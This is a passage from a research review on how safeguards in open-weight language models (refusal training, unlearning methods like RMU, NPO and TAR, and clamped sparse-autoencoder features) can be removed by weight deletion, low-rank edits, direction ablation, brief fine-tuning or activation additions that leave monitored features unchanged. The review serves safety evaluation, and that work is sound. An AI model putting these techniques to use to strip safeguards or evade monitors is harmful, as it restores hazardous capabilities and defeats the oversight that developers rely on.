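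Freezing these weights does little to protect refusal from fine-tuning in most of the cases tested. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on harmless instructions while freezing the weights most important for refusal. With 50 training examples, attack success was 91% whether they froze nothing or 48% of all weights, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 85%. Freezing helped noticeably only when the training set had ten examples. Fine-tuning apparently builds a way around the old mechanism, so an attacker can break refusal without changing these weights, even though deleting a few of them also works.

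Many parts of the model carry information about harm without being responsible for refusal, so classifier accuracy was a poor guide to which parts to remove. More than half of the model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) produced outputs from which a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads broke refusal less efficiently than removing the selected weights.

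### Toxic neurons that preference training left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a much smaller model, GPT-2 medium, and a milder harm, toxic language. They used DPO to make the model prefer non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the residual stream, which gave them a toxicity direction. They then picked the feed-forward neurons whose output weights aligned most closely with that direction, and which therefore push the model towards toxic words. DPO left these neurons' weights almost unchanged, but the neurons fired less because the residual stream reaching them had shifted.

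The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron typically has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If training adds 0.01 to one of its output weights and its activation is −0.1, the neuron contributes an extra −0.001 to the residual stream. One such contribution is negligible, but thousands of them can move the stream away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons.

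To reverse the training, Lee and colleagues enlarged the input weights of seven toxic neurons. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse. These neurons have 7,168 input weights, or 0.002% of the model's 355 million parameters.

Lee and colleagues explain that larger input weights widen the range of inputs that activate a neuron. But in their formula, which leaves out bias terms, a neuron fires when k·x is positive, where k is its input weights and x is the stream. Doubling k doubles k·x without changing its sign, so the neuron fires harder but on the same inputs (GPT-2's bias terms may change this somewhat). The edit may therefore have amplified the toxic neurons until they outweighed the effect of the training. Making the same edit to the original GPT-2 would help settle this. If its toxicity rose far above 0.453,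 the edit would be a general amplifier of toxicity.

A later study co-authored by Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), found that toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect. The researchers held the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model at the average values they had after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. DPO had shifted neurons throughout the feed-forward layers, slightly more than half of them away from toxicity and the rest towards it. Holding all the neurons that moved away from toxicity at their new values produced 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction. The figure can exceed 100% because the experiment leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity.

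### A small edit can undo a large change

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a tiny edit undid a safeguard that training had spread across the whole network. The success of a low-rank attack is therefore no evidence that the defence was low-rank. A short calculation shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a safeguard adds εI to a weight matrix W, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small number. This change has full rank. Suppose also that the harmful behaviour depends only on the output's component along one unit vector v. An attacker can then add −εvvᵀ, which has rank one. For any input t,

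v·(W + εI − εvvᵀ)t = v·Wt + ε(v·t) − ε(v·t) = v·Wt.

The harmful behaviour is back to what it was, although nearly all of the safeguard's change is still in the matrix.

Testing whether a defence is low-rank requires a different experiment and access to the original model. The researcher subtracts the original weights from the safeguarded ones, adds only the few largest rank-one pieces of the difference to the original model, and checks whether the safeguard appears. If it does, a low-rank repair exists, because subtracting the same pieces removes the effective part of the safeguard. If it does not, the defence is diffuse, though a low-rank attack may still succeed, as the calculation shows.

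### Pruning and brief fine-tuning after unlearning

Łucki and colleagues applied Wei and colleagues' selection method to the same safeguarded Zephyr models they had used to test ablation. They scored each weight on hazardous texts and on MMLU, then deleted the weights that mattered only for the hazardous texts. In a separate test, they deleted no weights and instead fine-tuned each model with low-rank updates on ten examples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

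| Safeguard | WMDP-Bio, safeguarded | Weights deleted | WMDP-Bio after deletion | Recovered share | WMDP-Bio after ten examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 0.9% | 54.0% | 70% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 2.4% | 50.4% | 62% | 57.0% | 80% |

Like ablation, deleting weights cannot add facts to a model, so the gains of 11 to 24 points must come from knowledge that the deleted weights were suppressing, at least as far as a multiple-choice score can show. MMLU scores fell by no more than about two points, but Łucki and colleagues used MMLU both to decide which weights to spare and to measure the damage, so abilities it doesn't test may have suffered more.

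The percentages in the table are a poor measure of each safeguard's size because they also depend on how good the search is. For RMU, 0.9% of seven billion weights is about 63 million weights, yet ablating three directions had brought back the whole score. RMU also trains only the feed-forward output weights of three layers, about 2.4% of Zephyr's weights, so its changes had to be concentrated. The percentages also don't rank the safeguards by strength. DPO had the largest set of suppressing weights, but deleting them recovered twice as large a share as deleting NPO's did.

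The fine-tuning result is the most informative because the ten examples excluded the hazardous material. They came from the retain set, which Łucki and colleagues call unrelated to the hazardous knowledge because it shares no material with the forget set, although it can include general biology. After this training, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Ten such texts could not have taught it 400 answers. If unlearning had removed the individual facts, an attacker would have to supply each one again. The fast recovery across the whole subject suggests instead that unlearning had added something like a switch that blocked many answers at once and that a little training could turn off.

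Better test-taking is unlikely to explain the gain, because it should have raised the model's MMLU score by a similar amount, and that score changed by less than two points. For NPO, five examples from the forget set brought the score to only 47.4%, less than ten examples without hazardous material did. This is another sign that the models were not relearning facts, though only a suggestive one because the numbers of examples differ.

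Training on harmless text could turn off RMU's switch because ordinary biological words set off its noise. When an attacker trains on general biology, the noise makes the loss high, and gradient descent can lower it quickly by damping the noise, which would also restore the hazardous answers. If this explanation is right, text without biological words should restore those answers more slowly, and RMU fails Chen and colleagues' condition that the edited weights be inactive on harmless text.

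Low-rank fine-tuning can produce only low-rank changes. The result shows that an attacker can easily find a low-rank change that undoes each safeguard, but it doesn't show that the changes NPO or DPO made were low-rank.

### Neurons that hide knowledge

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, propose an account of what such a switch consists of. They trained three-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models to forget facts about celebrities, using several unlearning methods. For every number h that a neuron produces, in both the attention and feed-forward parts of the model, they calculated

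influence of h = h · ∂P/∂h,

where P is the probability of the answer the model is supposed to forget. A positive influence supports the answer and a negative one opposes it. If a fact has a total support of 5, unlearning can make it disappear by reducing the support to zero or by adding an opposing influence of 5. In the second case the fact is still in the model, and anything that weakens the opposition brings it back.

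They found that opposition usually grew more than support shrank, and they call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". Łucki and colleagues' pruning results fit this account well, since deleting weights that oppose an answer should bring the answer back.

Yang, Kim and colleagues then retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest, where they had scored zero. The Llama model unlearned with RMU rose to 53%, and the one unlearned with gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, rose to 48%. The one unlearned with NPO reached only 18%. In deciding when to stop unlearning, the researchers treated 33% as the score for random answers, so the first two results show that facts came back, but the 18% does not. When they retrained the Llama models on 1,000 harmless instructions instead, none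 scored above about 33%. One Qwen model reached 64% after training on harmless data, but the evidence that such data restores these facts is otherwise weak.

An intervention by Yang, Kim and colleagues tests the account better. They added a penalty to gradient difference that holds negative influences at their earlier level, so training has to reduce the support. With this penalty, the Llama model recovered to 15% instead of 48%. When they retrained on 30% of the forgotten facts, Llama recovered to 14% instead of 55%, and Qwen to 29% instead of 43%. Preventing opposition made the facts harder to bring back, as the account predicts. But a developer who trains on this measure can no longer use it as an independent check, because training may have taught the model to store the facts in a way the measure misses. Isolated facts about celebrities may also be easier to erase than a body of connected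 scientific knowledge.

### When safety and ability share a subspace

An attacker who removes a safeguard's weights or directions wants to leave the model's abilities intact. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that the safeguard may not be separable from those abilities. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. For each one, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the version its developer had trained to be safe and helpful, and took the directions in which the weights differed most as a candidate safety subspace.

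They then fine-tuned the safe version on harmful replies or on mathematics problems. They kept only the part of the new weight change that lay inside the subspace, and compared this with keeping the part inside a random subspace of the same size. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain most of the change from harmful training but not most of the change from mathematics training. It captured no more of either change than the random subspace did. The part it captured had more effect than a random part for both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the largest directions of safety training are just those along which any training has a strong effect.

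The paper's results are less even than this conclusion suggests. In Llama 2 7B, keeping half of the possible directions preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% for random directions chosen from the same weight difference. It preserved 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for random directions, so in this model the subspace mattered considerably more for harm than for ability. Llama 3.2 1B showed the opposite pattern. Keeping a quarter of the directions preserved 35% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 13% for random directions, and 39% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 24%. Safety and ability clearly overlap, but how much seems to depend on the model.

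Two further experiments support the objection. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful replies. Removing the part of the weight change inside the subspace reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. They also compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training. The change from harmful training overlapped most with the one from mathematics training, and never most with the one from safety training, even though safety and harmful training affect the same behaviour in opposite ways.

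They report a similar overlap in activations, which is compatible with the evidence that one direction controls refusal. Suppose harmful and harmless requests both produce activations spread widely over the same plane, but the harmful ones average (0, 1) and the harmless ones (0, −1). A measure of overlap between the two subspaces would give its maximum value, yet the second coordinate would still carry information about which group a request belongs to. Only an intervention can show whether ablating that coordinate stops refusal.

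Sharing can also occur between different safety behaviours. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) identifies a two-dimensional subspace of activations for each of five kinds of refusal, such as refusing harmful requests and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing one subspace often changed the model's preference between refusing and complying as much for other kinds of refusal as for the targeted kind. These effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests affected many other refusals, while removing the one for harmful requests had a more local effect. Overlap between two subspaces showed which pairs could interact but did not reliably predict how strongly.

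This is a problem for a developer who wants to adjust one behaviour alone, but it matters much less to an attacker, who may be glad to remove several kinds of refusal with one edit. A loss of general ability would stop an attacker, but the preference that Sharma and colleagues measured doesn't test for that.

Most of the earlier findings hold up despite the objection. Wei and colleagues had already found that safety and ability overlap. Deleting the top refusal weights, or even the single most important rank, reduced the model to guessing. For their successful edits, they searched for the part of refusal that ordinary answers don't use. Ponkshe and colleagues instead tested whether the largest directions of a training update were specific to safety. They found that these weren't, which doesn't rule out a smaller separable part. Łucki and colleagues' pruning and fine-tuning results also hold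 up, because MMLU scores barely changed. Lee and colleagues' edit didn't depend on where the safeguard was stored, and it left ordinary writing about as good as before. But all of these results are for particular edits, and the evidence that refusal has a separable part comes from two models of one family.

A developer who compares a safeguarded model with its original and finds a low-rank difference still cannot conclude that removing it will leave the model's other abilities intact, because the same directions may also carry those abilities. The developer has to measure the loss for a specific edit. The overlap is also a greater obstacle for defenders than for attackers, because a defence that filters fine-tuning by subspace has to separate harmful from useful changes in every training run a customer might try, while an attacker needs only one edit that works on one model.

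## Internal analyses that misled, and breaks found without them

Examining a safeguarded model's internals can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. One such analysis made RMU look like the most thorough of three safeguards, although ablation could undo it completely. Other researchers have broken safeguards just by repeating published attacks. Researchers also disagree about whether some recovery tests measure the knowledge left in a model or teach it the answers.

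### Reading answers from the middle layers

A language model normally makes its prediction after the last layer, where it multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with one row for each token. The logit lens applies this final step early. If u_A is the row for the letter A and h is the activation at some layer, the lens scores that letter as

score of A = u_A · N(h),

where N is the model's final normalisation. It scores B, C and D in the same way and takes the highest as that layer's answer. The lens has no trained parts of its own, so a consistently correct reading is good evidence that the answer was present in the activations.

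Łucki and colleagues applied the lens to every layer of their safeguarded Zephyr models and reported each model's best layer. In the original model, correct answers became readable at layer 19, and the best layer scored 66.2% on WMDP-Bio.

| Safeguard | Ordinary answers | Best layer under the lens | Recovered share, lens | Recovered share, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 6% | 101% |
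| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 26% | 45% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% | 56% | 62% |

RMU ranks as the strongest of the three safeguards under the lens and the weakest under ablation. (The paper's text gives 56% accuracy for DPO under the lens instead of 48.2%, but the order would be the same.)

Łucki and colleagues concluded that the unlearning methods remove knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does. That may be true, but activations are a poor indicator of what the weights contain. RMU adds noise at layers 5 to 7, well before the layers where the answer becomes readable in the original model. The later layers received a corrupted input and probably never computed the answer, so the lens could not detect it. When ablation removed the noise, the same layers produced the right answers again.

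A failed reading can also mean that the answer is present in a form the lens misses. Suppose the correct letter's score is always 1 higher than the others, but the safeguard adds 5 to the score for B on every question. The lens then reads B every time and is right on about 25% of questions, although subtracting 5 from B's score would recover every answer. A successful reading would have shown that RMU had left the knowledge in place, but the failure could mean that the knowledge was erased, that the model hadn't used it on that input, or that the answer was in another form.

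### Clamped features and answers that came back

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and some recent defences clamp the features linked to an unwanted behaviour. The autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so

h = D(z) + e,

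where z is the list of feature values, D(z) is the activation rebuilt from them, and e is the remainder. The defence changes the chosen entries of z and usually adds e back unaltered.

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested whether clamping SAE features is enough to suppress a behaviour. They left the clamp on and searched for a small addition to the activation that would restore the model's original answer. To prevent the search from simply reversing the clamp, they required the addition to be at right angles to the directions from which the clamped features are computed. For example, suppose a feature depends only on the activation's first coordinate, and the answer depends on its component along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0, 5) leaves the feature unchanged but raises that component by 4. In a model 4,096 dimensions wide, clamping 100 features leaves at least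 3,996 dimensions for such additions.

In one test, they took the WMDP-Bio questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, then looked for orders in which the clamp made the model choose wrongly. This gave 91 suppressed answers, possibly from far fewer questions, because each order counts separately. An unrestricted search restored all 91, and the restricted search restored 90 with no measurable drift in the clamped features.

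The restriction was meant to prevent drift, and it did so with the loss of only one answer. A developer who monitors the clamped features therefore can't conclude that the behaviour is under control just because those features don't change. Cui and colleagues describe this as the difference between a causal handle, which changes the behaviour when someone moves it, and a complete bottleneck, which the behaviour cannot get around. In a similar test on refusal, they recovered the suppressed behaviour on 95.8% of valid prompts with little drift, mostly through e, the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not capture.

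The experiment is weaker evidence about what the model knows. Clamping doesn't change the weights, so nobody doubts that the model still has the facts. The search also optimised a separate δ for each case, aiming at the correct letter. A useful control would be to aim the search at wrong letters. If it succeeded just as easily, it would be steering the output rather than recovering an answer.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* shows that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. An evaluator who tested only production would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost French.

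### Testing whether refusal hides unlearned knowledge

In other cases, researchers propose a specific mechanism that turns out to be wrong. A short 2026 project by one researcher, which was not peer-reviewed, tested the guess that unlearned models still know the answers but refuse to give them. If so, ablating the refusal direction should raise the WMDP-Bio score. The project covered six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned by a different method. Before measuring recovery, the researcher used new harmful requests to check whether each candidate direction controlled refusal.

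Only one model, trained with a variant of RMU, had a direction that clearly passed. Ablating it lowered the refusal rate from 98% to zero, but the WMDP-Bio score did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. The researcher then ablated a different direction in the same model, found using the method Arditi and Chughtai had used to find RMU's junk direction. This recovered 61% of the lost score, while ablating random directions recovered no significant amount. The model had kept much of the knowledge, and a direction unrelated to refusal was suppressing it.

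The test did not work on the other five models. In one, ablation only partly reduced refusal, and three wrote text too incoherent to judge. The last model's unlearning method trains it to respond that it doesn't know, which makes it the most likely of the six to have knowledge hidden behind something like refusal. But it complied with most harmful requests before ablation, so there was little refusal to ablate. The project therefore refutes the guess for one method and doesn't settle it for the others.

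The guess was wrong, but it came close to a proper prediction because the researcher named the direction and the expected result beforehand and ran the controls.

### Breaks found by repeating published attacks

Some safeguards were broken before anyone had analysed the models' internals. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the fine-tuning attacks that the developers of TAR and RepNoise had used to test their defences. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code presented the examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, ran each attack five times and changed nothing else. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful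 as the unprotected one after the same attack.

TAR failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks on it. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45% on WMDP-Bio. In the repeated runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, compared with about 71% for the original model. The published figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate reports of single runs, but results varied widely between runs. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis at MIT, reports the same inconsistency. TAR resisted tampering better than models without a safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from one initialisation and fail from another.

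This variation favours the attacker, who can repeat a failed run. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20% of runs. A developer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing the safeguard hold, but an attacker who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of breaking it at least once. The attacker needs five runs on average, so the safeguard gives some protection, but much less than the developer's single test suggests.

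Small differences in the software also affected the attacks. When Qi and colleagues replaced the defenders' training programs with a widely used standard one, the attacks on both safeguards became more reliable. They also found that 75.3% of the items in RepNoise's test set were in the data used to train and attack the defence. With separate data and the standard program, the models with and without RepNoise did not differ significantly.

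The standard question format hid another weakness. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in that format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's chat format and took the answer from its full reply. A later version of TAR did not have this problem, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Its MMLU score reflected little of this damage, falling only from 65.7% to 55.0%.

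TAR's average score also hid its weakness to low-rank fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues counted 20 of the 28 attacks in TAR's original biosecurity evaluation as variations of one method on one dataset. Only two attacks used low-rank fine-tuning. Both got past the safeguard but hardly affected the average.

Standard attacks work on many other methods. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of removing harmful capabilities against a general set of five prompt-based and six tampering attacks, and reports that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. To be useful, an internal analysis of such methods has to improve on these attacks.

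### What an internal analysis would have caught

An internal analysis could have given some warning about TAR, and one of Qi and colleagues' attacks on it did come from a diagnosis. They plotted the loss during the attacks that often failed and saw it jump in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that oversized early updates were breaking the model, and inferred that a gentler start to the fine-tuning would get past the defence. With that change, the attack largely restored the WMDP-Bio score every time. Because they based the change on their diagnosis, this break should count in favour of studying how a defence works, even though the evidence came from training curves rather than activations.

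Simple arithmetic shows why the same safeguard can look unbreakable or useless depending on the step size. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature L, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηL. If ηL is 3, the factor is −2, so each step overshoots and doubles the distance. If ηL is 0.5, each step halves it.

A developer could measure the gradients at the released weights before running a full attack. Very large gradients would suggest that the safeguard works by making training unstable, and that stabilising the training might defeat it. Tamirisa and colleagues had reason to check this, because they chose their entropy objective partly in response to an earlier version that resisted mainly in the first few training steps. But the measurement could not predict which runs would succeed, because every run starts from the same released weights.

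Studying the model would not have revealed the fixed order of RepNoise's examples or the overlap in its data, because those faults were in the test. It might also have missed the early TAR model's dependence on format, because a researcher who recorded activations only in the standard format could have missed the knowledge for the same reason the original test did.

TAR's design also gave good reason to suspect that it left hazardous knowledge in the model. Its first stage pushes activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does, and Arditi and Chughtai had shown by July 2024 that ablation could recover much of what RMU seemed to erase. Their result was weaker evidence that the same ablation would work on TAR, because TAR's random vectors differ between inputs and may not share a direction.

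### Whether recovery tests teach the answers

Most evidence that unlearned models keep their knowledge comes from attacks that raise a test score. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some of these attacks may teach the model the knowledge they are supposed to recover.

Feng and colleagues' best evidence comes from Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU, ten for each. Fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of these questions significantly raised its accuracy on others it had not seen. The model had no knowledge of the invented authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns that the questions share. This conclusion depends on the training and test questions being about different people, which is how Feng and colleagues describe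 them.

They make a similar argument about the prompt attack on RMU, in which Łucki and colleagues put a string of 100 tokens before each question and reached 53.9%. Choosing one of four answers takes 2 bits, so specifying 55% of about 1,300 answers takes about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on six questions, so it is hard to see how the answers to over a thousand others could have got into it. The string could in principle hold those answers, since 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits.

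To support the idea, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it had memorised the answers, then used that model to optimise a string on seven questions. Placing the string before the questions raised the original Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The experiment doesn't show whether the string carried over information from the model that had memorised the test or helped the original model use knowledge that its first score didn't reflect.

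Feng and colleagues' objection to multiple-choice scoring seems stronger. With Łucki and colleagues' string, the model scored 53.9% when its answer was taken to be the letter it gave the highest probability, but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked the answers it wrote. Similarly, fine-tuning attacks largely restored the original accuracy when the model chose a letter, but not when the score depended on the probability of the answer's text, especially for NPO.

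The objection that an attack taught the model instead of recovering its knowledge is most serious for long fine-tuning on related material. In one of their attacks on TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on texts from the retain set, which had about 42,000 examples, and took the recovered score as evidence that the hazardous knowledge had remained. Those texts may have taught the model some relevant biology, or just how to handle biology questions. The objection is weaker for Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning on ten retain-set texts, which changed MMLU by less than two points. (Feng and colleagues cite a related result, 62.4% after training on five examples, as if the examples came from the retain set, but they came from the forget set.) The 2026 project on refusal provides a cleaner test because it fine-tuned its RMU model on school mathematics problems, which are very unlikely to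 teach hazardous biology. WMDP-Bio rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, while MMLU fell by 3.3 points.

Feng and colleagues did not examine direction ablation, and their charge of teaching hardly applies to it, even though ablation uses far more information than the 100-token string. Its three directions of 4,096 numbers each, stored at 16 bits per number, hold nearly 200,000 bits. But Łucki and colleagues found the directions by averaging activations over separate questions, not by searching for an edit that produced the right answers on the test. The charge applies much more strongly to Cui and colleagues' additions, which also edit activations, because the search aimed each one at a known correct answer.

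The scoring objection does apply to ablation, because Łucki and colleagues' 64.7% is also a multiple-choice score. In the 2026 project, the researcher read samples of what two ablated models wrote on questions they answered correctly only after ablation. The reasoning supported the answer in only 40% to 47% of cases. On questions the models had answered correctly both before and after ablation, the figure was 60% to 63%, so part of the shortfall comes from the models' generally poor writing. The samples were small, but they suggest that a recovered share of 100% on WMDP can overstate how much usable knowledge an attacker gets back.

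## Comparing many safeguarded models before they are attacked

The analyses so far each covered one safeguard or a handful, so they can't show how often an internal measure correctly predicts the outcome of an attack. Testing that requires taking the same measurement on many safeguarded models before any attack, then running the same attack on all of them. If the attack recovers less from the models that scored better, the measure has some predictive value. Researchers have made a few such comparisons since 2025, mostly of unlearned models. The comparisons forecast how much an attack will recover, but not which direction or weights the attacker should change, so the case studies are still needed.

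### Distance and straight paths

A simple candidate predictor is how far unlearning has moved the weights. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested it on small image classifiers. Models that small are practical to retrain from scratch without the images to be forgotten, which shows what perfect unlearning would look like.

They chose 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. A classifier retrained without these pictures recognised just under half of them. Several unlearning methods also lowered accuracy on them to around 50%, but fine-tuning on only the other training images then raised it to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning barely changed the retrained classifier's accuracy, so it was not teaching the missing pictures, and the unlearned classifiers must have kept some information about them.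 Most experiments on language models don't include a model retrained without the data, so researchers still disagree about whether models learn the answers during recovery tests.

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that a classifier is easy to restore if unlearning hasn't moved it far enough. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θᵤ the unlearned one, the distance is ‖θᵤ − θ₀‖, the square root of the summed squared changes. They also used a second measure, linear mode connectivity, which involves mixing the two sets of weights,

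θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ,

and testing the mixture at values of t between 0 and 1. If accuracy stays high throughout, a straight path of low loss joins the two models. If it drops somewhere in between, a barrier separates them.

A barrier separated the retrained classifier from the original. The unlearning methods that were least resistant to relearning produced no barrier and moved the weights only a little, while the more resistant methods generally moved them further. One method, which Siddiqui and colleagues designed to create a barrier, produced a large one without moving the weights far. It resisted relearning less well than their methods that did move the weights far, so they concluded that distance was the more reliable sign of resistance.

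Their main comparison plots about a dozen methods but gives no correlation coefficient. Better evidence comes from an intervention, in which classifiers they trained to move away from the original weights resisted relearning much better. But the most resistant classifiers also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, so some of the resistance may have come from general damage. It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. TAR, a safeguard for language models, added no resistance to these classifiers.

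A more basic reason to doubt distance is that it can't protect a model by itself and can at most correlate with whatever does. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their input and output weights, moves the model some distance in weight space. But the model still computes the same function and is just as easy to fine-tune.

### Scoring where the weights moved

Chen and colleagues made a similar objection in August 2026 and offered their score FRAG, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, as a replacement. It measures whether an update falls on weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text. Let xᶠ be the typical size of the activation that a weight W multiplies on forgotten text, and xʳ its size on retained text. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each weight gets two importance values,

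F = |W| · xᶠ / xʳ and R = |W| · xʳ / xᶠ.

If D is the list of squared weight changes, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where each cosine is 1 if the changes are distributed over the weights exactly as the importance is, and 0 if they fall only on weights without any.

For example, take two weights of size 1. The first has an activation of 4 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, and the second has the reverse. F is then (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). An edit to the first weight alone has a cosine of 0.998 with F and 0.062 with R, so FRAG is about 0.94. An equal edit to both weights has a cosine of 0.75 with each, so FRAG is zero. Doubling an edit doesn't change FRAG, because cosines don't depend on size. The gradient argument about silent channels is the reason to expect the score to work, since fine-tuning on retained text can hardly move weights that are inactive on it.

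To show the problem with distance, Chen and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The noise moved the weights by 404 units, nearly as far as their own unlearning method (443) and much further than RMU (26). Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the model had hardly unlearned anything. Distance would still have ranked it among the most robust, whereas its FRAG score was only 0.39%, compared with 9.20% for their method. This is a fair point against distance, but a developer could have ruled out the noisy model from its accuracy before the attack. RMU's FRAG score was 0.19%, lower than the noisy model's, although RMU had reduced accuracy further, to 47.9%.

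The main test used TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious material. Chen and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to Llama models of two sizes, with three sizes of forget set, to make 30 checkpoints. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on forgotten and retained text for one pass through the data and measured the rise in extraction strength. Extraction strength is one minus the fraction of an answer that the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 4 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.8.

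They compared the predictors by Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. It is −1 if a model with a higher score always recovers less, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A useful predictor of robustness should therefore have a correlation close to −1. FRAG reached −0.78 and distance −0.36.

The researchers developed one of the five methods, FRP, which deletes weights chosen by the same importance values that FRAG uses. FRP models are therefore almost certain to score well, and including them could make FRAG look more accurate than it is. Without them, the correlation was −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance. If the data followed a bell curve, −0.74 would mean that in a random pair of models, the one with the higher score recovered less about 77% of the time. A correlation of −0.10 would mean about 53%, hardly better than guessing.

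### How far to trust the FRAG correlations

The 30 checkpoints come from only five methods, and models unlearned by the same method tend to behave alike, so the effective sample is smaller than 30. Even if the 24 checkpoints without FRP were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.74 would run from about −0.88 to −0.48.

The paper's appendix lists the distance, FRAG score and recovery of each checkpoint. The listed distances reproduce the published correlations at both model sizes, but the listed FRAG scores do not.

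| Predictor | All 30 checkpoints | 24 without FRP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, as published | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| FRAG, as published | −0.78 | −0.74 |
| FRAG, from the listed scores | about −0.6 | about −0.3 |

Rounding does not fully explain the gap. Perhaps Chen and colleagues used a different version of the score for the published correlations. When they compare importance measures, they label FRAG's own term |W|xᶠ, without dividing by the retained activation. If the lower figures are right, FRAG still does better than distance overall, but without FRP it does slightly worse than distance on the smaller model.

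Whichever figures are right, FRAG mostly separates two groups. Three of the five methods (gradient difference, NPO and RMU) are dense: they change a large share of the weights slightly. The other two, FRP and an older pruning method, are selective: they set a small share of the weights to zero. The dense checkpoints all score between −0.002% and 0.016%, those of the older pruning method between 0.2% and 1.6%, and those of FRP between 2% and 6%. Selectively edited models mostly recovered less when attacked, so the gap between the groups is enough to produce a strong correlation.

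The FRAG score is of little use within the dense group, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A dense update changes the weights that matter for forgotten text about as much as those that matter for retained text, so the two cosines nearly cancel, and the small difference left may reflect little about robustness. With the smallest forget set, the three-billion-parameter RMU model scored 0.016% and NPO 0.004%, which predicts that RMU is more robust. But after the attack, RMU's extraction strength rose by 0.646 and NPO's by 0.068. Over the nine dense checkpoints at each size, the listed scores give a correlation of about +0.4 for the smaller model (the wrong sign) and −0.1 for the larger. This limits the score's practical use, because a developer choosing between common unlearning methods is often choosing between dense ones.

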